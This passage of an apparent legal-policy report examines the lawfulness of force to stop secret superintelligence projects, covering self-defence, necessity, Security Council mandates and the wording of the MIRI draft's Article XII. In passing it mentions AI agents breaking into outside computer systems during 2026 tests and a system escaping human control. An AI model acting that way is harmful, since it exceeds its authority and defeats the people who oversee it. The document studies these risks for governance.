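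The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, during negotiations over its nuclear programme. Israel's defence minister called the operation pre-emptive. According to Middle East Eye, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said it would create the conditions for Iranians to "take their destiny into their own hands". Article XII forbids using an operation as a pretext for regime change, but this case shows how easily a government can combine that aim with stopping a weapons programme.

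The State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, published the American justification almost two months later. He claimed self-defence and the collective self-defence of Israel, and cited "Iran's malign aggression over decades" (quoted in Open Legal Blog Archive, 2026). He argued mainly that the two countries were already in an armed conflict, so the United States did not have to show again that force was necessary. He did not argue that an Iranian attack had been imminent.

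Just Security replied that a continuing conflict does not show who started it, and that the Trump administration had itself declared the 2025 war over. Rubinstein also identified no Iranian attack on either country since June 2025. His theory would be dangerous if states applied it to AI, because a government in a long-running conflict could attack its opponent's data centres without showing that they posed an imminent threat.

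America's allies mostly avoided the legal question. Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026) reports that Britain, France and Germany said they had not taken part, while Canada and Australia supported American action to stop Iran from obtaining a nuclear weapon. Several Gulf states condemned Iran's retaliation, and India called for dialogue, according to the Chinese state newspaper China Daily.

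International lawyers were again much more critical than governments. An essay published in Just Security within days of the attack reported a broad consensus that it exceeded the limits of Article 51. The law professors Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen suggested that the mild official reactions reflected dissatisfaction with the existing law, which might have to change. Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* rejected their argument and called the attack a war of aggression.

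Customary law can change when states act differently and claim a legal right to do so. Canada and Australia claimed no general right to preventive force, and the three European governments did not call the attack lawful, so their statements are weak evidence that the rule has changed. But they suggest that a powerful state could now strike an AI project unlawfully without much criticism from its allies.

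### Whether a training run could be an armed attack

Few lawyers have written about force against AI development. *The Role of AI in Determining Necessity and Proportionality* notes that even the use of AI in decisions to start a war has received little attention compared with its use during one. In September 2026, Koh and Walton's *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* urged international lawyers to help regulate AI in response to warnings from technology executives. A month later, Future of Citizenship's *Pacta sunt servanda...ab AI?* asked how international law governs the use of force to stop rogue AI.

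Those who want a broader right of self-defence could start from the Bethlehem Principles. Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, published them in 2012 to address attacks by terrorist groups, which may give no warning. He proposed judging whether an attack is imminent by several factors, only one of which is the time left before it. Legal officials in Britain and Australia later endorsed this approach. The table applies his factors to a secret ASI project.

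| Factor | Argument for imminence | Argument against |
|---|---|---|
| Nature and immediacy of the threat | A system could become dangerous soon after training, or during it | Nobody knows which training run would produce ASI |
| Probability of an attack | Many experts put the risk of extinction from AI at around 10% | That estimate covers all future AI, not one project, and most of the risk is not of a deliberate attack |
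| Pattern of armed activity | AI agents broke into outside computer systems in 2026 | Those intrusions were limited and happened during tests |
| Scale of the harm | Possibly everyone on earth | A large potential harm does not show that it is close |
| Other chances to act | Perhaps none once ASI exists | Inspections, sanctions or a chip shut-off may still work |

The scale of the harm and the lack of a later chance to act are the best arguments for force. If a system were weeks from escaping all human control, and nothing else could stop it, insisting that the victims wait for an attack would make the right of self-defence worthless. Webster's formula might fit, since there would be no choice of means and little time to deliberate. But the enforcers would need to know a great deal about the system, and detecting an oversized training run would not give them enough information.

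The main objection is that there may be no attack to anticipate. Bethlehem's factors for judging whether an armed attack is imminent presuppose that somebody is preparing one. A company that trains a model is running calculations on its own premises, and if it loses control of the model, its own country is among the victims. When the Chernobyl reactor spread fallout across Europe in 1986, other states did not treat the accident as a Soviet armed attack.

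Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American law professors, concluded in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* that China's development of AI was "extremely unlikely" to amount to an imminent armed attack or a use of force against the United States, which ruled out a response in self-defence. They were writing in 2024 about competition for technological advantage, and models are now far more capable. Their reasoning still applies to a training run, because better capabilities do not by themselves turn research into an attack.

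The case for self-defence is stronger against a government that means to use ASI to conquer its rivals than against a loss of control, the danger that most worries Scher and colleagues. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) mentions earlier calls by AI analysts to seize a "strategic monopoly" through superintelligence. If a hostile state announced such a plan and was close to carrying it out, the threatened states would have a serious argument for acting first. Article XII treats deliberate conquest and loss of control in the same way. The draft's presumption that an unauthorised run is aimed at ASI does not strengthen the case for self-defence, since a state can intend to build ASI without intending to attack anyone.

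Even a valid claim of self-defence permits force only against whoever is responsible for the armed attack. *The Best Available Self-Defense* (Opinio Juris, 2026) argues this about Iran's drone strikes on a gas complex in Abu Dhabi, a Saudi pipeline and a hotel in Dubai during the 2026 war. The states it struck had not attacked Iran. The same rule would protect a country that merely hosted a data centre where a foreign company trained its model. Some governments claim that they may also act when a host is unwilling or unable to stop an attack from its territory, but others reject that doctrine.

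### Dangers without an attacker

Necessity is a separate legal defence for emergencies that nobody intended. It can excuse a breach if the breach is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The International Law Commission cites the *Torrey Canyon* as an example. In March 1967 the Liberian-registered tanker ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, and began to leak oil. After other methods failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn off the remaining oil, and no state protested.

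Necessity seems a more natural defence than self-defence for a state that acts against an uncontrolled AI system, because such a system resembles a leaking tanker more than an invading army. Necessity might cover a brief intrusion to shut down an escaped system, but probably not an air strike on a data centre. It does not excuse an act that seriously harms another state's essential interests or violates a peremptory norm. The leaking tanker *Torrey Canyon* was abandoned at sea, whereas a data centre is usually on another state's territory, has staff inside and may also run hospitals' software.

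Some cyber operations may not need either defence. Corn and Jensen thought that data poisoning (corrupting the data used to train a model) would probably not be a use of force. It could still be an unlawful intervention if it coerced the other state in matters it has the right to decide for itself, such as its economic policy. They concluded that a carefully designed operation might break neither rule. Many writers consider Stuxnet a use of force because it destroyed machinery, although no state had said so when Corn and Jensen wrote.

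Even without Article XII, a party to the MIRI draft might therefore be able to lawfully slow a non-party's project by tampering with its training data. A cyberattack that destroyed the site's power equipment would be much harder to justify legally. Article XII groups both with military action, so it does little to clarify which actions ordinary law already permits.

### What the clause could still do

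Even where Article XII could not make an attack lawful, it could improve the evidence for a later claim of self-defence. The agreement would produce chip declarations, inspection reports and records of failed sanctions, which would help a state show that force was necessary. But the draft lets an attacker delay its public statement until "security permits", whereas Article 51 of the UN Charter requires a state to report acts of self-defence to the Security Council immediately. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice treated a failure to report as a sign that a state may not have believed its own claim. The draft should at least require an immediate report to the Security Council as well as the public statement.

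The clause would also put governments' views on record. If most states signed a text that called ASI development a threat to every state, an attacking state could cite it as evidence of how governments understood Article 51. One treaty would not change the Charter, and states outside it could object, but the signatories would find it harder to argue later that the danger was too speculative to count as a threat.

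The clearest legal effect would be on the parties' own right to respond. States can give up their own claims and countermeasures, so a promise not to impose sanctions over another party's Protective Action would generally bind them, subject to any Security Council order. That promise would be harder to keep if the target were an ally. Suppose a party has a defence treaty with a non-party, and the coalition bombs a data centre there. The defence treaty may oblige the party to help its ally, while Article XII bars it from treating the bombing as a justification for force. If the bombing is unlawful under the Charter, the ally may ask for help in collective self-defence, and the party will have to break one of its promises or argue that the operation did not meet Article XII's conditions.

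## Authorisation by the UN Security Council

The Security Council can make force lawful against a state that has not consented to it, which a treaty cannot do. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, members agree to carry out the Council's decisions. A government that stayed out of an AI agreement could therefore still face binding sanctions or a lawful attack.

### From a threat to the use of force

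Before the Council can authorise force under Chapter VII of the Charter, it must make a finding under Article 39, usually that there is a threat to the peace. The Charter does not define this term, and the Council has interpreted it more broadly over time. In 2004 it applied the term to the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in general, and in 2014 to the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. The Ebola case shows that a threat to the peace does not require an attacker, so Article 39 fits an uncontrolled AI system much better than the right of self-defence does.

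Article 40 lets the Council call for provisional measures while it considers a case, which for AI could mean pausing a training run. Article 41 covers measures short of force, including interrupting trade and "means of communication", a 1945 phrase that would probably cover a data centre's internet connection. The Council does not have to try these measures before it authorises force under Article 42, so in an emergency the whole procedure could take only days.

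A decision needs at least nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member, and an abstention does not count as a veto. Even if all five permanent members vote in favour, they need the support of at least four of the ten elected members. A state that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but this rule does not apply to decisions under Chapter VII, so a permanent member can veto action against itself.

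### Why willing states do the fighting

The UN Charter provides for the Security Council to have troops at its disposal. Members were to promise forces in special agreements under Article 43, and a committee of the permanent members' military chiefs was to direct those forces. Negotiations stalled in the late 1940s, partly because the Soviet Union wanted each permanent member to contribute equal forces and the United States did not. No state has signed an Article 43 agreement.

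The Council has instead relied on states willing to provide forces. Two days after North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, it recommended that members help to repel the attack, and it later asked the United States to name a commander. The Council could act only because the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings. In 1966 it called on Britain to stop tankers, by force if necessary, from bringing oil to the port of Beira for the white-minority government of Rhodesia. Resolution 678, which authorised the 1991 war against Iraq, was far broader, and authorising willing states has since become the Council's usual method. Most lawyers accept it, partly because Article 48 lets the Council choose which members carry out its decisions.

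States that volunteer to use force under a Council authorisation bring their own money, commanders and aims, and the Council cannot make any state volunteer. Few states could disable a guarded data centre in another country, and the most capable include the United States and China.

### What the Council may hand over

The law professor Danesh Sarooshi set out the limits of this practice in *The United Nations and the Development of Collective Security* (1999). He argued that because the Charter gives Chapter VII powers to the Council, anyone else who uses them must stay under its overall authority and control. In his view, the Council must define the purpose clearly enough to tell whether a state is keeping to it, supervise the operation, which requires regular reports, and be able to change or end the mandate. He also argued that the Council cannot delegate the Article 39 finding at all.

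Niels Blokker, another international lawyer, reached similar conclusions in "Is the Authorization Authorized?" (2000). He found that after the very loose mandate against Iraq, the Council began to set time limits and ask for more reports. These conditions come from scholars and from the Council's own practice. No court has annulled an authorisation for failing to meet them, so the Council's members have to insist on them when they vote.

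The power to end a mandate is the hardest of these conditions to secure. In a 1993 article on the Council's legitimacy, the law professor David Caron described a "reverse veto". If a measure has no end date, the Council needs a new decision to stop it, and any permanent member can veto that decision. A permanent member that needed eight other votes to start an operation can therefore keep it going alone. When Caron wrote, the United States could prolong the sanctions against Iraq in this way. One remedy he discussed was to include a different voting rule for termination in the original resolution.

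In 1999 the Council authorised a NATO-led force in Kosovo for an initial twelve months, to continue "unless the Security Council decides otherwise". The mandate was still in force a quarter of a century later. The European Court of Human Rights accepted in 2007 that the permanent members' ability to veto termination reduced the Council's control over the mission, but did not think the veto alone meant that the Council had lost control.

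If the Security Council authorised enforcement of an AI agreement, any permanent member could veto renewing the mandate if it had an end date, or veto ending it if it did not. The UN sanctions on North Korea have no end date, so they stay in force until the Council lifts them. The panel of experts that monitored them needed renewal every year, and its work ended after Russia vetoed the renewal in March 2024.

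### Two recent mandates

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2793* (2025), on Haiti, and *Resolution 2803* (2025), on Gaza, both authorise willing states to use "all necessary measures", the Council's usual phrase for force. But the two resolutions leave the Council with very different amounts of control.

| | Haiti, Resolution 2793 | Gaza, Resolution 2803 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Threat to international peace and security, under Chapter VII | Threat to "the regional peace", with no mention of Chapter VII |
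| Command | A Force Commander chosen by a group of partner states | A unified command "acceptable to" the Board of Peace |
| Reports to the Council | From the force's Special Representative and the UN Secretary-General | From the Board of Peace, every six months |
| Expiry | After 12 months, since extended to 31 March 2027 | 31 December 2027 |
| Vote | 12 to 0, with 3 abstentions | 13 to 0, with 2 abstentions |

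In Haiti, armed gangs control large parts of the capital. Resolution 2793 replaced a Kenyan-led mission with a Gang Suppression Force of up to 5,550 people, which may act independently or with the Haitian police. The partner states, which include the United States, Canada and Kenya, provide strategic direction and choose the Special Representative, who draws up the rules of engagement in consultation with the Force Commander and the Haitian government. The force had nine months to give the Council a strategy with benchmarks for success.

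China, Russia and Pakistan abstained from the vote on the Haiti force. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Authorizes Transition of Multinational Security Support Mission in Haiti* (2025), China's delegate said that the force's composition and rules of engagement were unclear, and Russia's was concerned about an unrestricted mandate. Denmark voted in favour but warned that the Council rarely authorises anyone to "neutralize" opponents. Haiti's delegate replied that the threat far exceeded the earlier mission's mandate, in effect arguing that restraint had already failed. China was right that the Council had voted before seeing the rules of engagement. But Haiti's government wanted the force and has a say in those rules, which makes abuse somewhat less likely.

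In July 2026 the force's Special Representative, Jack Christofides, told the Council that it had a command structure and a first base and had carried out some operations, but was still at an early stage (ABC Color's *La ONU renueva seis meses el mandato de la fuerza* (2026)). On 29 September the Council extended the mandate for six months instead of another twelve, with the same three states abstaining (Xinhua's *UN Security Council extends mandate of Haiti Gang Suppression Force* (2026)). The American delegation said that the force was "starting to work", while China's still doubted that outside troops should be the main answer (Infobae's *El Consejo de Seguridad de la ONU prorrogó seis meses la misión* (2026)). The Council also renewed its arms embargo, travel ban and asset freeze in October, so it is using Articles 41 and 42 together. The Council does not run the force, but it regularly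 decides whether to extend the mandate.

The Council has less control in Gaza. Resolution 2803 endorses President Trump's plan to end the war between Israel and Hamas. It lets states work with a new Board of Peace, which Trump chairs, to create an International Stabilization Force. The force is to demilitarise Gaza, protect civilians, help secure the borders and train police. It may also take on "such additional tasks as may be necessary" for the plan, so the people running it can decide part of its purpose. The board guides the force and also writes the reports that the Council would use to judge it.

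The missing reference to Chapter VII is probably not fatal, since the Charter does not require the Council to name the chapter it is using. But the omission gives opponents an argument that an explicit reference would have prevented.

The United Nations' *Security Council Authorizes International Stabilization Force in Gaza* (2025) reports that China abstained and called the resolution "vague and unclear" about the structure and terms of reference of the board and the force. Russia also abstained. Its delegate feared that the resolution would be a "fig leaf" for American and Israeli experiments, and said that peace enforcement could make the force a party to the conflict. Pakistan voted in favour, although it had asked for a clearer mandate and did not get one. Panama's delegate said that "the perfect is the enemy of the good", and many members accepted the gaps because the alternative seemed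 to be more war.

The gaps soon had practical effects. Israel did not let the force into Gaza for a year. On 29 November 2026 its caretaker government approved an "initial pilot" with "one mission: disarming Hamas", according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Israel approves limited International Stabilization Force mission to enter Gaza* (2026) described this mandate as narrower than the Council's. The board had mobilised only $280 million of the $17 billion that donors had pledged, according to Noroeste's *Israel da luz verde a una fuerza internacional en Gaza*. Its envoy, Nickolay Mladenov, still called the pilot a "critical and meaningful step", according to Arab News' *Collapse of Gaza ceasefire would leave no peace plan to return to*.

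Because it controlled the territory, a government outside the Council decided when the force could enter and which tasks the force could perform. A state hiding an ASI project would be even less likely to let troops in, so a mandate against it would need volunteers prepared to fight their way to the data centre.

Resolution 2803 combines an end date with a reverse veto. Until 31 December 2027, the United States can veto any attempt to end the mandate early, and its president chairs the body that directs the force. After that date, Russia or China could veto an extension. If the Security Council delegated enforcement to the MIRI draft's Executive Council, the United States and China would similarly direct the operations, and each could veto an attempt to stop them.

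### How an AI agreement could use the Council

The simplest way to link an AI agreement to the Security Council is a referral clause like the one in the IAEA's statute. Any UN member can already bring a dangerous situation to the Council under Article 35 of the Charter, so the clause's value would be in the evidence, since a report from inspectors is harder to dismiss than an accusation from a rival. But the clause would work against the strongest members only if the body making the referral decided by majority, as the IAEA's board does, and not by consensus, as in the MIRI draft.

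A standing resolution could go further. In Resolution 1540, adopted unanimously in April 2004, the Council used Chapter VII to require every state to outlaw the acquisition of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by non-state actors and to control exports of related materials. It also set up a committee to review implementation. The Council had made similar general rules against terrorism in Resolution 1373, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. An AI version could require every government to license large training runs, track advanced chips and report to a committee. It would bind states that had refused to sign a treaty, which would close much of the gap that non-parties leave in the MIRI draft.

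Resolution 1540 has two limits that an AI version would have to overcome. It targets non-state actors, which it defines as those not acting under a state's lawful authority, so a copy of it would not cover a government's own ASI project and probably would not cover a company that the government had licensed. It also does not authorise force. Britain, one of its sponsors, assured worried governments that any enforcement would need a new Council decision. Some states objected even to the duties it does impose. India, for example, was concerned that the Council's fifteen members were legislating for all other states.

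A standing resolution that authorised force would conflict with Sarooshi's conditions. The Beira mandate let Britain judge which ships were probably carrying oil for Rhodesia, but the Council had already identified the threat. A mandate to stop any future ASI project would let the enforcing states decide which project was a threat, a finding Sarooshi thought the Council must make itself. The Council could reduce the problem by defining the trigger narrowly. For instance, it could authorise states to disable a cluster above a certain size only after an independent body had certified that its owner had refused inspection. Even then, the Council would be approving attacks on unknown targets years in advance, and it would still have to choose between the two risks of an end date.

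The permanent members could also promise in advance not to use their vetoes. In 2015, France and Mexico proposed voluntary restraint in cases of mass atrocity. Under a code of conduct from the same year, all Council members would pledge not to vote against credible action to prevent or stop genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. More than 100 states have joined the code, including France and Britain, but the United States, China and Russia have not. The pledge is not legally binding, so a government can break it when an ally is accused. A treaty could make it binding, as the United States proposed for atomic energy in the Baruch Plan of 1946. But a veto cast in breach of the treaty would probably still count, because the UN Charter sets the Council's voting rule.

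The United States and China could prevent any of these arrangements from being adopted. If they allowed one, they could still protect themselves later by using their veto, even if they had promised not to. The UN General Assembly can recommend collective measures when a veto blocks the Council, but most lawyers think its recommendation cannot make an unlawful attack lawful.

The Council could be more useful if the United States and China both wanted to stop a secret project in a third country. They would need seven more votes and no veto from Russia, Britain or France. Such agreement is possible, since the Council unanimously imposed sanctions on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test, but it may not last. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored those sanctions.

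### The Council's record on AI

The Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and its second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). When it debated AI again in September 2025, speakers disagreed about whether to govern AI centrally or leave governance to individual states (CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*). On 31 December 2025 Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement that recalled the Council's responsibility for peace but took no position on governance. The Stimson Center, a research organisation in Washington, attributed the statement's careful wording to divisions among UN members over whether the Council should have any role in governing AI.

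The meeting of 23 September 2026 was the first to focus on safety risks from increasingly capable systems, including loss of control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France, which chaired it, argued that AI falls within the Council's remit because it makes expertise in cyber, biological and chemical attacks more widely available. This argument could support an Article 39 finding about misuse, because the Council has already treated the spread of biological and chemical weapons as a threat to the peace. It would be a much bigger step for the Council to find that training a model is itself a threat.

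Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with systems to evaluate and verify what frontier models can do (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)). Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards and rapid reporting of incidents. Both proposals would help establish facts, but someone else would have to handle enforcement.

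The permanent members disagreed widely on AI regulation. Kratsios rejected a global regulator. Russia's delegate wanted each state to decide on its own controls, as Xinhua reported in Chinese. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulatory frameworks and emergency response mechanisms, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), and Britain and France also favoured regulation.

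The Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* concludes that the Council lacks regular access to technical expertise and has barely worked out when AI could amount to a threat under Article 39. It also finds that the permanent members do not agree enough to create a dedicated body for AI, which rules out a committee like the one under Resolution 1540 for now. It recommends adapting existing tools, for example through regular briefings and a clearer understanding of how Article 39 applies.

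Latvia held the presidency in November 2026 and arranged another debate on new technology and conflict. At the debate, Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (An ninh Thủ đô's *Tổng Thư ký Liên hợp quốc*). But Latvia's ambassador had already said that the Council did not intend to write global rules for AI, a task she left to the General Assembly. According to Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency*, Latvia and Greece instead set up an informal expert group on emerging threats.

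## How mandates are worded and how ambiguous ones are read

A mandate to use force is often only a few sentences long, and the governments that act on it are the first to interpret it. No court automatically reviews their interpretation, so a dispute over a phrase such as "all necessary means" can last for decades.

### Why drafters leave mandates vague

Some vague clauses result from haste, but negotiators also write them on purpose. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Byers, 2004) collects examples. In 1976 Israeli commandos freed hostages at Entebbe airport in Uganda without Uganda's consent. When states then negotiated a convention against hostage-taking, developed countries wanted as much room as possible to protect their nationals, while developing countries feared that rescues would become a pretext for intervention. Both groups could accept the 1979 convention because it neither grants nor denies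 a right to rescue hostages by force.

A government may also want vague wording to keep its freedom of action. After the Six-Day War of 1967, Security Council Resolution 242 called for Israeli withdrawal "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The French version refers to *the* occupied territories, which suggests all of them. Israel pressed for the ambiguity, and some delegates would accept only the English version or only the French.

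Vague wording sometimes lets parties avoid admitting that they disagree. If American and Chinese negotiators could not settle whether an AI agreement allowed air strikes, they might write that parties "may take appropriate measures", and each government could then tell its public that it had won.

### The rules of interpretation

Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires states to interpret a treaty in good faith, giving its words their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. They must also consider later practice that shows the parties agree on the meaning. Under Article 32, the negotiating records can confirm a reading, but they can determine the meaning only if the Article 31 method leaves it ambiguous or obscure, or produces an absurd result.

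Article 33 covers treaties in several languages, whose authentic versions normally have equal authority. If two versions still differ after the interpreter applies the other rules, the interpreter adopts the meaning that best reconciles them. This could matter for an American-Chinese agreement, where a translator could render "credible" evidence in Chinese as *kexin* (believable) or *kekao* (reliable). The second arguably sets a higher standard.

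Security Council resolutions are not treaties, so the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties does not apply to them directly. The International Court of Justice explained how to read them in its 2010 advisory opinion on Kosovo's declaration of independence (paragraph 94). It said that Articles 31 and 32 of the Convention may provide guidance, but that interpreters may also need to consider what Council members said when they adopted the resolution, other resolutions on the same issue, and the later practice of UN bodies and affected states. The Court did not rank these sources, so each side in a dispute can emphasise the ones that help it.

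Michael Wood, later the British Foreign Office's chief legal adviser, proposed a similar method in a 1998 article and returned to the subject after the Kosovo opinion. He wanted interpreters to look for the Council's intention as expressed in its words, read in the circumstances, and to give fine details of wording less weight than they would in a treaty. The German lawyer Jochen Frowein was stricter. He argued that only clear words should authorise force against a state, because that state had no part in writing the resolution.

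Byers thinks that a method like Wood's leads fairly easily to a presumption in favour of force when a state has defied the Council's demands. But in the best-known case, Wood himself advised the British government in January 2003 that invading Iraq without a further Council decision would be unlawful. His method can evidently support either conclusion.

### Resolution 678: "all necessary means"

On 29 November 1990, almost four months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, Resolution 678 gave Iraq until 15 January to withdraw. After that, states cooperating with Kuwait could use "all necessary means" to enforce the Council's demands and "to restore international peace and security in the area". The resolution had no end date.

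Some commentators thought the last phrase, on restoring peace in the "area", could cover an occupation of Iraq or the removal of Saddam Hussein. Lobel and Ratner (1999), in *Bypassing the Security Council*, reply that restoring peace means returning to the situation before the invasion, which is how nearly all Council members described the aim when they voted. The word "area" was also unclear. A UN legal opinion on its use in an earlier Iraq resolution found that it had no geographic definition and that its meaning depended on context and purpose.

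Resolution 687 set the terms of a formal ceasefire in April 1991, including disarmament and inspections. In 2003 the United States and Britain argued that it had only suspended the permission to use force in Resolution 678, and that a serious ("material") breach by Iraq revived that permission. Before the invasion, the US Justice Department had described the older resolutions as "continuing authority to use force". In a letter to the Council on 20 March 2003, the United States argued that the basis for the ceasefire no longer existed, according to Mary Ellen O'Connell's addendum to Kirgis's *Armed Force in Iraq* (2003).

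Those who believed in revival could point to a precedent from January 1993, when American, British and French aircraft bombed Iraqi targets after the Council had found Iraq in material breach. Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali said the raid had a mandate under Resolution 678.

The drafting history favours the opponents. As Lobel and Ratner recount, the first American draft of the provisional ceasefire would have affirmed the coalition's right to resume its offensive if Iraq did not comply, but the Council adopted weaker language. The first American draft of Resolution 687 would have let states use "all necessary means" to guarantee the border between Iraq and Kuwait, and Council members rejected that too. India stated that the final text let no country act unilaterally, and the sponsors did not contradict it. Since the Council refused to give states standing permission to defend the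 border Iraq had just violated, it is unlikely to have implicitly given them standing permission to enforce inspections.

### Resolution 1441: "serious consequences"

The Council adopted Resolution 1441 unanimously on 8 November 2002, after eight weeks of negotiations. It found Iraq in material breach, gave it a final opportunity to disarm and warned of "serious consequences" if it did not. If inspectors reported obstruction, the Council would meet "to consider the situation".

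The British attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, argued that the finding of material breach revived the 1990 authorization to use force. In his view, the Council had to discuss any further breach but did not have to make a decision, because the negotiators had not adopted a proposal to require one.

France and Russia saw no authorisation of force in the resolution. When the Council had wanted to authorise force before, it had used the words "all necessary means", which this resolution did not contain. The Council had also attached no legal consequence to the finding of material breach. After the vote, every member, including the United States and Britain, confirmed that the resolution had no "automaticity", meaning that it did not automatically trigger war. But the American ambassador added that it did not stop any state from enforcing earlier resolutions if the Council failed to act.

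Byers concludes that the Council's members knew the text would support both sides. RFE/RL (2002) reports that American officials had already said in October that an earlier draft would authorise them to take military action, so their reading can't have surprised anyone. France and Russia gained inspections and a delay. Byers suggests they also preferred the United States to rely on Council resolutions, even with a doubtful argument, rather than claim pre-emptive self-defence, since that claim could have weakened the general rules on force.

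Some of his evidence is less convincing. According to press reports, the French ambassador in Washington urged American officials in February 2003 to rely on their own reading of the first resolution instead of seeking a second. That shows France was willing to accept the ambiguity three months after the vote, but not that it had planned it.

On 7 March 2003, Goldsmith privately advised Prime Minister Tony Blair that there was a "reasonable case" for revival, but that a further resolution would be the safest course and a court might well disagree with him. His public statement ten days later included none of these doubts. The opponents' reading is better, mainly because of the 1991 drafting history, but no court with jurisdiction over the dispute has ruled on it.

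### Resolution 1973: protecting civilians in Libya

On 17 March 2011, as Muammar Gaddafi's forces approached the rebel-held city of Benghazi, the Council adopted Resolution 1973, which authorised states to take "all necessary measures" to protect civilians under threat of attack. Ten members voted for it, and Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstained. The Council had clearly authorised force this time, so the dispute was about the purpose of that force.

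On the narrow reading, which was roughly Russia and China's position, NATO could enforce the no-fly zone and destroy tanks advancing on a city, but it could not help the rebels win. On the broad reading, Gaddafi's government was itself the threat, so protecting civilians included destroying his command centres and weapons across the country. In April the American, British and French leaders wrote that their mandate was not to remove Gaddafi by force, but that NATO must continue its operations as long as he was in power. In practice, this made his fall the condition for stopping.

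NATO was still bombing Gaddafi's forces in September 2011, when the rebels were besieging Sirte, a city loyal to him. That is hard to justify as protecting civilians from him. A committee of the British House of Commons concluded in 2016 that a limited intervention to protect civilians had drifted into regime change.

States complied better with the resolution's most specific limit, which excluded "a foreign occupation force of any form". No state occupied Libya, although several sent small numbers of special forces and evidently did not consider them an occupation.

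NATO's broad reading of its Libya mandate made later agreement in the Security Council harder. In October 2011 Russia and China vetoed a resolution on Syria that did not authorise force, and Russia's ambassador said that the Council could not consider Syria separately from the Libyan experience. Both governments had other reasons to oppose the text, but NATO's reading of the Libya mandate gave them a good argument against it.

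### The case for narrow readings, and the reply

Lobel and Ratner want states to read unclear authorisations from the UN Security Council narrowly unless clear evidence shows that the Council intended more. They argue that the UN Charter allows force only in the common interest and as a last resort, and that a Council divided over its aims should debate them again before states use force. As a warning, they point to the United States, where presidents treated laws such as military budgets as implied permission for war and Congress gradually lost influence over the decision to fight.

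They apply the rule to an operation's aims, not its tactics, because many governments would reject limits that reduced military effectiveness. They concede that aims and tactics can be hard to tell apart. In Libya, bombing a command centre could be a tactic for protecting a town or a step towards overthrowing the government.

The legal scholar Anthony D'Amato thought it unrealistic to demand unambiguous authorisation. Ambiguity can let a government tolerate an operation it could not openly approve. In April 1991 Resolution 688 condemned Iraq's repression of its civilian population but did not authorise force. The United States and its allies relied on the resolution to set up safe havens in northern Iraq, and its vague text allowed China to acquiesce. If everyone had expected a strict reading, the allies would have needed explicit authorisation, and China might have vetoed it.

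This is a real drawback, but D'Amato's own method shows the danger of the alternative. He read the Council's unanimous condemnation of Israel's 1981 attack on the Osirak reactor as covert support for the attack. If condemnation can count as approval, the wording of a resolution no longer limits what anyone can do.

Orakhelashvili (2010), in *Unilateral Interpretation of Security Council Resolutions*, is more confident than Byers that lawyers can establish what a resolution means. He calls an interpretation unilateral when a state, for political reasons, reads the text as meaning more or less than the Council agreed. This test works well for Resolution 1973, where the Council had agreed on a purpose. It is harder to apply to Resolution 1441 if, as Byers argues, the members knowingly left their disagreement unresolved.

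### Article XII, phrase by phrase

Some of the vague phrases in Article XII of the MIRI draft are probably meant to give states flexibility, and others look like drafting mistakes. None are compromises between governments, because governments have not negotiated the draft. The table gives two readings of each of five phrases that the draft does not define.

| Phrase | Narrow reading | Broad reading | What depends on it |
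|---|---|---|---|
| "credible evidence" | Evidence that outside experts could test and would accept | Intelligence that the acting state believes | Whether one informant is enough |
| "imminently intends" | Has decided to start within days | Will probably decide to start before long | Whether a half-built data centre is a target |
| "activities aimed at" ASI | Work by people who mean to build ASI | Any unauthorised training run above the limits | Whether an ordinary commercial model could justify an attack |
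| "emergencies and time-sensitive situations" | The project could succeed before sanctions or an inspection took effect | Any ASI project, because AI advances quickly | Whether a state may skip the milder measures |
| "measured" | Small and precisely targeted | Planned with some care | Whether other parties may impose sanctions on the attacker |

Under the Vienna Convention, the agreement's purpose would support the broad readings, since Scher and colleagues want to prevent ASI anywhere on earth. Their notes support the narrow readings, because they describe "narrowly targeted airstrikes" after all other diplomacy has failed, which is stricter than the article. But the notes are not part of the agreement, and a court would treat them at most as preparatory work.

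A lawyer could argue that "credible evidence" sets a higher standard than the "credible information" needed for a challenge inspection, because the drafters chose a different noun, but that argument is weak without a definition of either phrase.

The adverb in "imminently intends" is misplaced. Read literally, the phrase describes a government that is about to form an intention, which no intelligence service could reliably detect. The drafters presumably meant a government that intends to start imminently, and Article 31's requirement of good faith supports that reading. But "imminently" could still mean next week or, for a data centre that takes two years to build, next spring.

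The draft's presumption about unauthorised training runs supports the broad reading of "activities aimed at", but it does not cover every violation listed in Article XII. If a company hid a cluster of chips but trained nothing illegal on them, the acting state would still have to show what the company intended.

Article XII expressly covers non-parties, but only for activities "in violation of" the agreement's main rules, which do not bind non-parties. Read literally, the reference to non-parties would have no effect. A court would probably read it as covering conduct that would violate those rules if the state were a party.

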